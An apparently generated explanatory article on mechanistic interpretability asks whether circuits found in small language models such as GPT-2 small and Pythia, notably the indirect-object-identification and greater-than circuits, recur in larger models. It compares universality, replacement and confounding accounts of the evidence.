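# Interpretability findings from small language models that failed to hold at larger scale

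## How small models are studied, and what it means for a finding to hold

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Much of their work on language models began with small ones: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in versions of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training); the smaller models in Pythia, a family EleutherAI built for research; and toy transformers with one or two layers that researchers train themselves. The models most people now use are far larger. Researchers have to check case by case whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in a large one, and the answer depends a good deal on what they count as the same mechanism.

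### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

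Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They described it as a communication channel that does no computing itself, but that every component takes its input from and adds its output to.

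Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results, multiplies that sum by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the current position. The weights determine where information comes from and the matrices determine what gets moved, so a researcher can study the two separately. The heads in a layer also work independently and their outputs are added together, so researchers can talk about a single head's contribution. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total.

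Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), sit between the attention layers and work on one position at a time. Their hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and Nanda's group left MLPs out of their toy models because they had made so little progress on understanding MLPs, and called the omission a major weakness. The early circuit work that followed focused more on attention heads than on MLPs.

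### Circuits, and the tools for finding them

A competent model continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The right answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might detect the repeated name and discount it, or it might rely on some cruder regularity of word order. To explain how GPT-2 small does the task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out an IOI circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and other components, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

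To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the normal sentence but fed every connection outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted version, in which Mary does the giving. If the model still ranks "Mary" above "John", the circuit is faithful to the behaviour. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

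The simplest way to find out whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Setting the output to zero is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output being there. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they switched to replacing each output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that there is a name at that position but removes the information about which name it is.

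Both versions can make a component look less important than it is. Some heads contribute nothing to a task until a researcher disables another head, and then supply part of the missing output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation showed only 30% of the original head's effect.

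Activation patching gives finer control because it swaps in an activation from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, explains it with two landmarks. The experimenter runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and notes the output. The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with its saved Eiffel Tower value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language of the prompt, not the landmark.

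The direction of the swap also matters, because an experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss most of a circuit. Copying activations from the normal run into the corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on them. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one has no effect.

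All these experiments need a measure of how much the output changed. Most use the logit difference, which for IOI is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since words such as "the" could also follow. The logit difference suits transformers because whatever a component adds to the residual stream translates almost directly into an addition to the score. Probabilities change less evenly. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. One weakness of the logit difference is that a patch that damages the model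 indiscriminately can raise it just by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, but a model doesn't necessarily store information in those units. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a surname. They commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is roughly a sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, so their definition includes an expectation about how larger networks behave.

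A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means that a network uses such nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and Hume's group showed this in 2022 in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, and a network can filter that out only if few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also gives a reason to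 expect small and large models to differ, since larger models have wider layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the theory's main question as how wide a layer must be for its features to be recoverable. The 2022 group wrote of its own toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Researchers usually separate overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their SAE converts an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. The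 rows of M are the dictionary's features. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. A larger α gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most or intervene along its direction, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit of a following "s". Examples this clear make the method look somewhat better than it is. When GPT-4 described the first five features in one dictionary, the activations that a language model predicted from those descriptions had correlations with the real ones of between −0.11 and 0.57.

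### Why researchers began with these models

Elhage and Nanda's group deliberately started with the simplest models, transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also take a single earlier token into account. Researchers can read these rules directly from the weights. Other toy models have ordinary layers but learn only one artificial task, such as a form of arithmetic.

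GPT-2 was a real language model with public weights. OpenAI released it in stages during 2019 while it studied the potential for misuse, starting with 124 million parameters, then 355 million, 774 million, and finally 1.5 billion, the last along with its code. Older papers often call the smallest model "117M", which OpenAI later attributed to a counting error. OpenAI released only the final weights for each size, so they don't show how a mechanism formed during training.

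In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes on the same public text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. They saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, at successive points in training. The smallest model in the suite now has 14 million parameters. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of the five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. These extra runs let researchers distinguish differences between sizes from differences between runs of the same size.

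The dimensions of the eight original models, from Biderman and colleagues, show what a change of size involves:

| Parameters | Layers | Residual stream dimensions | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 |
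| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 |

A larger model does not always have more layers or attention heads. The 1.0-billion-parameter Pythia model has fewer layers than the 410-million one and fewer heads than the 160-million one. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture as well as size, because Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel and encodes word positions differently.

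Limited computing power also keeps some studies to smaller models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason. Tigges and colleagues studied behaviour in Pythia models up to 12 billion parameters, but they too lacked the computing power to include the two largest in their search for circuits. Patching components one at a time takes more runs in models with more components, so researchers studying larger models often use approximations that estimate all the effects at once.

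There is no official boundary between small and large models, but the largest GPT-2, at roughly 1.5 billion parameters, is a convenient one because most of the classic results come from models that size or smaller.

### What it means for a finding to hold

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a researcher reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. Taken literally, a reader would learn almost nothing about any other model from this finding. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job even if the same model were trained again from different random weights. A claim that carries over to other models has to take another form, and Trott borrowed a way of framing it from neuroscience, where no two brains match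 cell for cell either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models may correspond.

The functional axis concerns what the components do. Two models correspond on it if both have heads that link adjectives to nouns and disabling those heads harms each model to a similar degree. Trott regards this as the minimal standard, and probably the only axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The developmental axis concerns when the components appear during training. For example, the heads might appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens. The positional axis concerns depth, which can be absolute or relative. A head in layer 6 of Pythia-160M and one in layer 12 of Pythia-410M are in different layers, but both are halfway through their models.

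The relational axis concerns how components connect. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, relies on another head that passes on information about the previous token, and this pairing may recur across models. The configurational axis concerns geometry, such as whether heads with the same function have weights in the same region of weight space. It is the least explored of the five. Trott finds evidence that induction heads correspond across models on the other four axes but knows of no work that has checked this one.

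A finding can easily hold on one axis and fail on another. In Trott's measurements on small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at predictable times but in much less predictable layers. It would then be fair to say that small and larger models both have previous-token heads, but not that the head is in layer 3. Even if a larger model has the same kind of head, it may depend on it far less. Reporting that a finding "replicated" or "failed to scale" is therefore not very informative without naming the axis.

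The most fragile part of a finding is the specific component it names, which can lose its role even if the model's size doesn't change. Tigges and colleagues followed a successor head in Pythia-160M, a head that raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Towards the end of training, head 9 in layer 5 lost this function while head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it, and performance on the task that relies on such heads stayed steady. A head's absence from the same place in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that anything important has changed.

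The algorithm is the series of steps that the components carry out together. For IOI, the steps are to find the names, discount the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The same steps can run on different heads, or on more of them. A larger model might also reach the same answers by different steps, and researchers could not detect the change from its answers alone. A changed algorithm matters more than any other failure to anyone hoping to learn about large models from small ones, and it is harder to establish than a missing head.

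The method can also fail, which leaves the question of the mechanism open. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corrupted input could change the result of a patching experiment, in tests on models no larger than 6 billion parameters. The wording of the task matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided familiar tasks into variants, including seven for IOI, and tested whether a circuit from one variant explained the same model's behaviour on another. This held in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. Two teams using slightly different IOI sentences could therefore find different circuits in the same model. If one team had used a small model and the other a large one, size would look like the cause of the difference.

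The rule for comparing circuits can produce the same illusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which three quarters of the weights had to be zero. The two models shared most of their selected attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke those ties at random.

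## Three views on whether small-model findings carry over

Researchers who believe in universality expect mechanisms found in small models to recur in larger ones, because models trained on similar text face the same problem. Others expect replacement, in which a larger model has the capacity for better solutions and these displace the ones found in small models. A third group attributes many of the differences blamed on size to confounding, where a simultaneous change in architecture, training data or measurement method was the real cause.

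### Universality: mechanisms recur

The universality claim comes from research on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of an image classifier called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they made three claims that they described as speculative, the last being that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Earlier researchers had found correlated neurons in separately trained networks and suggested a similar idea, which they called "convergent learning". Olah's group thought correlation was weak evidence, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same pictures. They wanted to see the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, in several models.

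Their evidence didn't establish that, and they called it anecdotal. They had found neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, in four different image models. These are simple visual features, and they weren't comparing models by size. But they explained why the answer matters. If every species had completely different cell parts, biologists would study only a few important species. Similarly, if universality is mostly false, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed that some lessons might transfer and others might not.

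*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguished two forms of universality. In the strong form, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, models follow the same principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The paper tested both forms on toy networks that learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock face. The networks turned each input into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices and gave the highest score to the answer that matched the product. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and many different speeds of rotation work. The networks consistently learned this algorithm, but the matrices they used, and the order in which they learned them, varied with the random starting weights and the training settings. This supports the weak form and counts against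 the strong one, even without any change of scale. Someone who accepts the result would expect a large language model to share GPT-2's algorithms but not its particular heads.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed argument for universality across sizes in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They argue that many different processes produce text, and that a model can't predict text well without carrying out some of the same computations. They suppose that prediction divides into separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, which a model either has or lacks. Models should learn these skills in roughly the same order, starting with the ones that come up most often, because those reduce the loss most. A larger model gets further in this order, so it should have every skill a smaller one has, plus some rarer ones.

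The hypothesis would also explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the *k*-th skill on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1). A model with the first *n* skills then has an excess loss proportional to *n*^−α, which is the total loss from all the skills it lacks. If each skill takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has about *N*/*C* skills, so its excess loss falls as *N*^−α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 17% lower loss.

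When toy networks were trained on 500 small subtasks of unequal frequency, the larger ones solved more subtasks, roughly in order from most to least frequent. The evidence from language models is more limited. Michaud's group sorted 10,000 of Pythia-70M's correct predictions into apparent skills, but the method took too much compute to run on larger models, so they couldn't check whether a bigger Pythia makes those predictions in the same way. They concede that perhaps scaling instead "totally changes what networks learn".

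Comparisons of circuits across models give some support to the view that findings carry over. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found GPT-2 small's IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), with minor differences. They argued that a fairly small set of general-purpose components might explain much of what large models do. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that, for pairs of image models, the features both models share (typically a few hundred) recover 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy.

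Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader prediction. As models grow and train on more varied data, they argue, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model sees only images and another only text. They give three reasons:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves models less room to differ.
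- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it.
- Training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models.

*Contextures* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument about size. A network can compute only some functions of its input. As the network grows, the set of functions it can compute approaches the set of all possible ones, and its learned representation approaches one that doesn't depend on the architecture.

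Huh's group measured convergence using captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they listed the nearest neighbours of the image in a vision model and of the caption in a language model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh's group leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

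Trott points out that if representations converge, mechanisms may too. In Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, attention to the previous token grew along more similar curves in pairs of larger models. This fits the hypothesis, but Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed.

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that large models will resemble each other, but not that small models will resemble large ones, so it is of limited help to someone studying small models. Huh and colleagues themselves say that a model with 1 million parameters might detect a dog quite differently from one with 1 billion.

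### Replacement: scale changes the mechanism

A model too small for the best solution can only learn one that fits, and two small models may learn different ones. A larger model must still do what the smaller one did, as supporters of universality point out, but it doesn't have to do it the same way. For example, a small model might memorise common sums, while a larger one has room for a procedure that works on any numbers and makes the memorised sums redundant.

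Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed a replacement of this kind for in-context learning, which they measured as accuracy on a task after ten examples in the prompt. They conjecture that models learn induction heads early because the copying rule is simple, and that these heads then help function vector heads develop. Function vector heads encode the task that the examples show, and eventually account for most in-context learning. As evidence, they found that some induction heads became function vector heads during training, and that ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more, relative to ablating induction heads, as models grew. They say their results "challenge strong versions of universality".

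They also considered the possibility that the heads that seem to change roles actually perform both, and that their induction scores drop only because their attention is spread over more jobs. They thought this less likely because ablating function vector heads with little induction behaviour still did a lot of damage. Even if the stepping-stone account is right about training, it doesn't necessarily explain differences between sizes, since one mechanism could give way to another during training in models of every size.

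Even if a model's internals change with scale, larger models needn't be harder to understand. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, describes Olah's suggestion that models might become easier to understand for a while as they get stronger. Very simple models would be easy to interpret, and somewhat stronger ones would have confused concepts. Models a little above human level would have crisp concepts again, and still stronger ones would have increasingly alien concepts. Daniel Filan replied that the evidence was weak because, although stronger image classifiers seemed to have more human-like concepts, nobody understood how the networks constructed them. In *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Neel Nanda doubts that language models follow this pattern, since one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

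### Confounding: size gets the blame

GPT-2 small and a recent large model differ in size, attention design, training text, and tokenization. If a circuit found in one is missing from the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) makes this case for attention design. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own matrices for deciding where to attend and what to move. Many recent models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of these matrices, so disabling one shared set disrupts all of them. Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in a few heads. Comparing Pythia with the Qwen2.5 models, Venkatesh found that attention design predicted concentration better than parameter count did. But the two families also differ in training data and tokenization, and Venkatesh acknowledges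 that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without the sharing.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* supports the same view for the task of comparing numbers. Among models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the Qwen models had very similar circuits at different sizes. In other families, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components, even though the models behaved similarly.

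The measuring method can mislead too. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because circuits built from neurons seemed to need too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to where researchers measured the neurons and how they estimated each one's effect. After changing both, they found neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even Yin and Steinhardt, whose results support replacement, name the choice of metric, ahead of model size, as the main reason they disagree with earlier work on induction heads. Earlier researchers had measured how much lower a model's loss is late in the context than early on, which doesn't track few-shot accuracy well.

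The Platonic hypothesis faces the same objection. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores can rise with model size even if the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. Suppose two models turn *n* inputs into vectors of independent random numbers, with *d*₁ and *d*₂ dimensions. The true covariance between any two coordinates, one from each model, is zero, but the sample covariances are not exactly zero, and the expected sum of their squares is *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1). After normalisation, this leaves a baseline score that grows roughly as *d*/*n*, so wider models look more alike.

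Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 36-layer models have 1,296. With more pairs, the best match will be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that the vectors no longer corresponded, then recomputed the scores, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence disappeared in measures that compare whole representations. Models still matched significantly on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Huh's main measure was the overlap of nearest neighbours, so that narrower result is better supported than the claim that models converge on one representation.

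Researchers still disagree about what this means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the comparison changed two properties of the measure at once: whether it covers nearby items or the whole representation, and whether it uses numerical values or which items are related. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) place the competing criteria in a single lattice, a kind of mathematical ordering, and attribute the conflicting results to the criteria's different positions in it. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. A claim that two models represent the world alike therefore has to specify the criterion, much as a claim that they share a circuit has to specify the axis.

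### What each view predicts

The three views are compatible more often than their supporters' disagreement suggests. A large model could have induction heads, as universality predicts, but rely on them less than a small model does, as replacement predicts. The size of that difference could depend on the metric, as those who suspect confounding would expect. The views conflict only when they make different predictions about the same finding on the same axis.

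Some of the predictions below come from the researchers themselves, and others are extrapolations from their arguments.

| | Universality | Replacement | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Larger models carry out the same steps, perhaps on different or more heads | Larger models use other steps, or rely much less on the old heads | Circuits vary more between model families than between sizes within a family |
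| Neurons | Neurons with the same function reappear | What neurons respond to changes as models get wider | Neurons look more or less useful depending on where and how researchers measure them |
| Training | Models learn skills in a similar order, and larger ones get further | Early mechanisms lose their role to better ones, especially in larger models | Differences in timing follow the data, the training settings or the metric |
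| Features | Larger models keep the small model's features and add rarer ones | More general features take over from simpler ones | Some apparent differences or similarities vanish under a fairer comparison |

### Questions that evidence can answer

- Does a larger model do the task by the same steps? The same steps on different heads would fit universality, while a different procedure would be the clearest evidence for replacement.
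- If both models have a component, how much does each depend on it? If the larger one depends on it much less, that supports replacement, even though the component survived.
- Do mechanisms that form early in training last? If they fade only in larger models, that supports replacement. If they fade at every size, the cause is more likely to be longer training.
- Does the larger model still have the small model's features? Michaud's account requires it to keep them and add others, so widespread loss of common features would count against it.
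- Does the difference remain between models that share an architecture and training data? If it disappears, or if models of equal size from different families differ just as much, size was probably not the cause.
- Does it remain under another reasonable metric? If it doesn't, that supports confounding.

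## Do circuits for simple language tasks survive in larger models?

Researchers have described a few circuits for simple tasks in enough detail to check each step in another model. Two of the best known come from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). One performs indirect object identification (IOI) and the other compares years. In larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, researchers have found much the same steps, usually carried out by different attention heads, and often by more of them. The most detailed of these checks only cover models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

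### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted the heads into seven classes. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output but lets the change reach only chosen components, such as the logits or one later head. This distinguishes heads that raise the score for "Mary" directly from heads that act by influencing other heads.

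The main computation has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. With help from previous-token heads, they attend to "and", the word after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output reduces the attention that the next group of heads pays to John.
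3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its score.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, but the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Altering only the name caused less than 8% of that drop. So the induction heads here mainly pass on position, whereas researchers first described them as copying tokens.

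The team tested whether name movers copy names by passing the vectors for individual names through each head's weights. For name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The last two classes are negative and backup name movers. The two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which is usually the right one. The team speculated that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong. The eight backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones stop working. Disabling all three ordinary name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

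The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it isn't a complete explanation. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the logit differences that remained. These were similar when the team removed random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found some where the gap was almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. The team also left the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first.

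Knowing the circuit did help them find inputs that cause errors. The model relies on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated Mary too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated John instead caused almost no errors.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that GPT-2 small reuses every part of the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names, with extra connections from the repeated Mary into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The original circuit, run alone, did better than the full model on these sentences, but this was an artifact of lacking any connections that could detect the second Mary, so that only John registered as a duplicate. A circuit can therefore get the right answers on a new kind of sentence without describing how the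 model processes it.

### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. GPT-2 small gives valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

The greater-than circuit relies much more on MLPs than the IOI circuit does. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 compare it with possible end years. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next fifty, which fits how long wars tend to last. No single neuron does the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in the layer-10 MLP together approximate it. When Hanna and colleagues ran everything outside the circuit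 on activations from sentences whose start year ended in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

The same circuit accounted for 88.9% of performance on sentences about price ranges. It also runs on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 small wrongly predicts later years. The model doesn't use the circuit on "1732 is smaller than 17" and repeats 32 instead. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

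### The same tasks in Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training:

- IOI, using 70 sentences.
- Greater-than, with 200 sentences like Hanna's.
- Gendered pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should lead to "he" rather than "she".
- Subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are".

They measured behaviour in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. To save computing time, they used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried activations from a corrupted sentence. They kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections for the circuit to meet their 80% threshold.

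All the models except the 70-million-parameter one reached roughly the same performance on these tasks. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The relevant heads also appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed after about 2 billion tokens in most models, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterwards. Successor heads formed at around the same time. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while performance on IOI was improving or just before. This fits Michaud's account, in which models of every size learn the most useful skills first. But all Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the timing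 might vary more between models trained on different data.

Pythia-160M's successor head lost its function during training, and so did head 6 in layer 4, which became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over as name movers, and performance remained stable.

To find out whether the algorithm changed when the heads did, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each IOI step came from heads of the expected kind. They did this for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

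- Of all the direct effects that heads had on the logit difference, how much came from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of earlier words that the model already strongly predicts?
- Of the effects on the name movers, how much came from S-inhibition heads?
- Of the effects on the S-inhibition heads, how much came from induction and duplicate-token heads?

The first share was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even while heads were changing roles. This is good evidence that the main steps last through training and recur in models up to 17 times larger. The larger models may also use other mechanisms, because a share of 50% means that heads the researchers couldn't classify account for half the effect at that step.

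Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, while larger Pythia models do, so a study of only the smaller model would have missed them. Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, where they are the negative name movers, but help in Pythia. By the time they act in Pythia, the model already predicts both names strongly, and the heads mostly suppress the wrong one because it occurs twice. Size is unlikely to explain this reversal, since the heads also help in Pythia-160M, which is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small.

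Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of circuit components was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. With at most six model sizes to compare, the lower figures could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to several heads sharing a role that fewer heads perform in a small model. Larger models' circuits also tended to change less from one checkpoint to the next.

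The authors warn that their tasks are easy and that all the models come from one family. They think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. The choice of tasks probably favours universality, because if a 160-million-parameter model already does about as well as a 12-billion one, the larger model has little to gain from a better method. These tasks are therefore a weak test of the replacement view.

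### Using the IOI circuit to correct errors in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of these didn't attend to either name. Merullo and colleagues later did a fuller analysis and found every type of head from the original circuit.

They also found that the negative name mover changed from harmful to helpful within the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 medium, one such head attends to the second "John" and lowers John's score, which makes it the most important single contributor to the right answer.

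Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to study a task that GPT-2 medium does badly. Each prompt in their version of Colored Objects contains one solved example and then a question such as "On the table, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter. What color is the pencil?" The model always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

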